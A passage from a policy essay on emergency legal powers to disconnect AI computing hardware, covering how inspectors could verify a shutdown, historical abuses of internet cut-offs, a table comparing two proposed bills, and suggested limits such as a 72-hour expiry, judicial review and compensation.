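0.9³⁰ = 0.04, or 4%

If the owner keeps only one rack working, inspectors will miss it 90% of the time. In that case, they would need the seals and cameras, or a full search.

A complete shutdown is in one respect easier to verify than a limit on how people use their computers. To check a limit, inspectors need to learn something about the programs, which may hold commercial or military secrets, whereas checking that a machine has no power reveals very little. However, inspectors could miss a site that nobody has declared. Records of chip sales would help them notice missing accelerators, and expiring chip licences might one day make the missing ones useless, but neither would account for every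 chip already sold.

All of this takes weeks to arrange, so it suits a planned pause. In an emergency, governments would at first have to rely on assurances given by telephone and on their own satellite data.

### Abuse of the power, and the lack of one

A government that can disconnect computers may do it for the wrong reasons. Egypt cut off almost all of its internet for about five days during the protests of January 2011. China cut most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after the riots of July 2009. In both cases the authorities could cite public order, but they also stopped many people who had done nothing wrong from communicating online.

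Democracies also stretch emergency powers beyond their original purpose. In May 2025, a week before a Michigan utility planned to close an old coal plant, the Department of Energy used section 202(c) to keep it open. Klass and Owen (2026) write in *The President and the Power Grid* that state and federal regulators had already found that the grid didn't need the plant. The order cost the utility more than $100 million within months. If officials can call that closure an emergency, they could call many things an AI emergency, including a chatbot that embarrasses the president or a company that refuses a government contract.

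An official could put pressure on a company just by threatening an order, without having to prove anything. Under the American bill, the Secretary could take five days to consider a company's request, and a company earning $137 million a day would lose about $685 million of revenue in that time.

These are good reasons to draft the power carefully, but they don't show that having no such power is safer. Without a specific law, officials facing an emergency will use whatever existing law they can, as the Commerce Department apparently did in June. A law written for another purpose has no safeguards designed for disconnection. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins faced a similar debate in 2010, when critics attacked their cybersecurity bill as an "internet kill switch". The senators replied that the President already had a much broader power under section 706, and that their bill would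 give the government a narrower one. The bill failed, and section 706 remains in force.

The two current proposals differ a good deal in how they would restrain the person giving the order.

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before the order | Two other senior officials | None stated |
| Expiry date for the order | None | None |
| Report to the legislature | Yes, with no deadline | Within seven days, and ministers must seek a debate |
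| Review by a court | Appeals court in Washington | High Court, for action taken to enforce an order |
| Compensation | Not mentioned | The High Court can award it |

The worst fault in both is that they have no expiry date. American surveillance law is a better model. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. Officials could likewise order a disconnection immediately, but the order would end after 72 hours unless a judge had seen the evidence and extended it. The limit would be shorter because the harm to a business builds up faster.

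The law should also tie each order to particular machines and a particular kind of harm, such as continuing attacks on other people's computers. An order could then cover one hall in one building, but not a company's whole service or a city's internet. Officials should have to try isolating the machines first unless they can explain why that wouldn't work. If the alarm proves false, the government should pay for the lost business, which would make officials a little more careful and operators much more willing to obey.

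With limits like these, abuse seems less dangerous than having no usable power, at least for stopping a known machine for a few days. A wrongful order would cost money that a court could later return. Abuse is a greater danger with a power to shut down a region's networks, because millions of people would lose their means of communication and the government would be strongly tempted to use the power against them.
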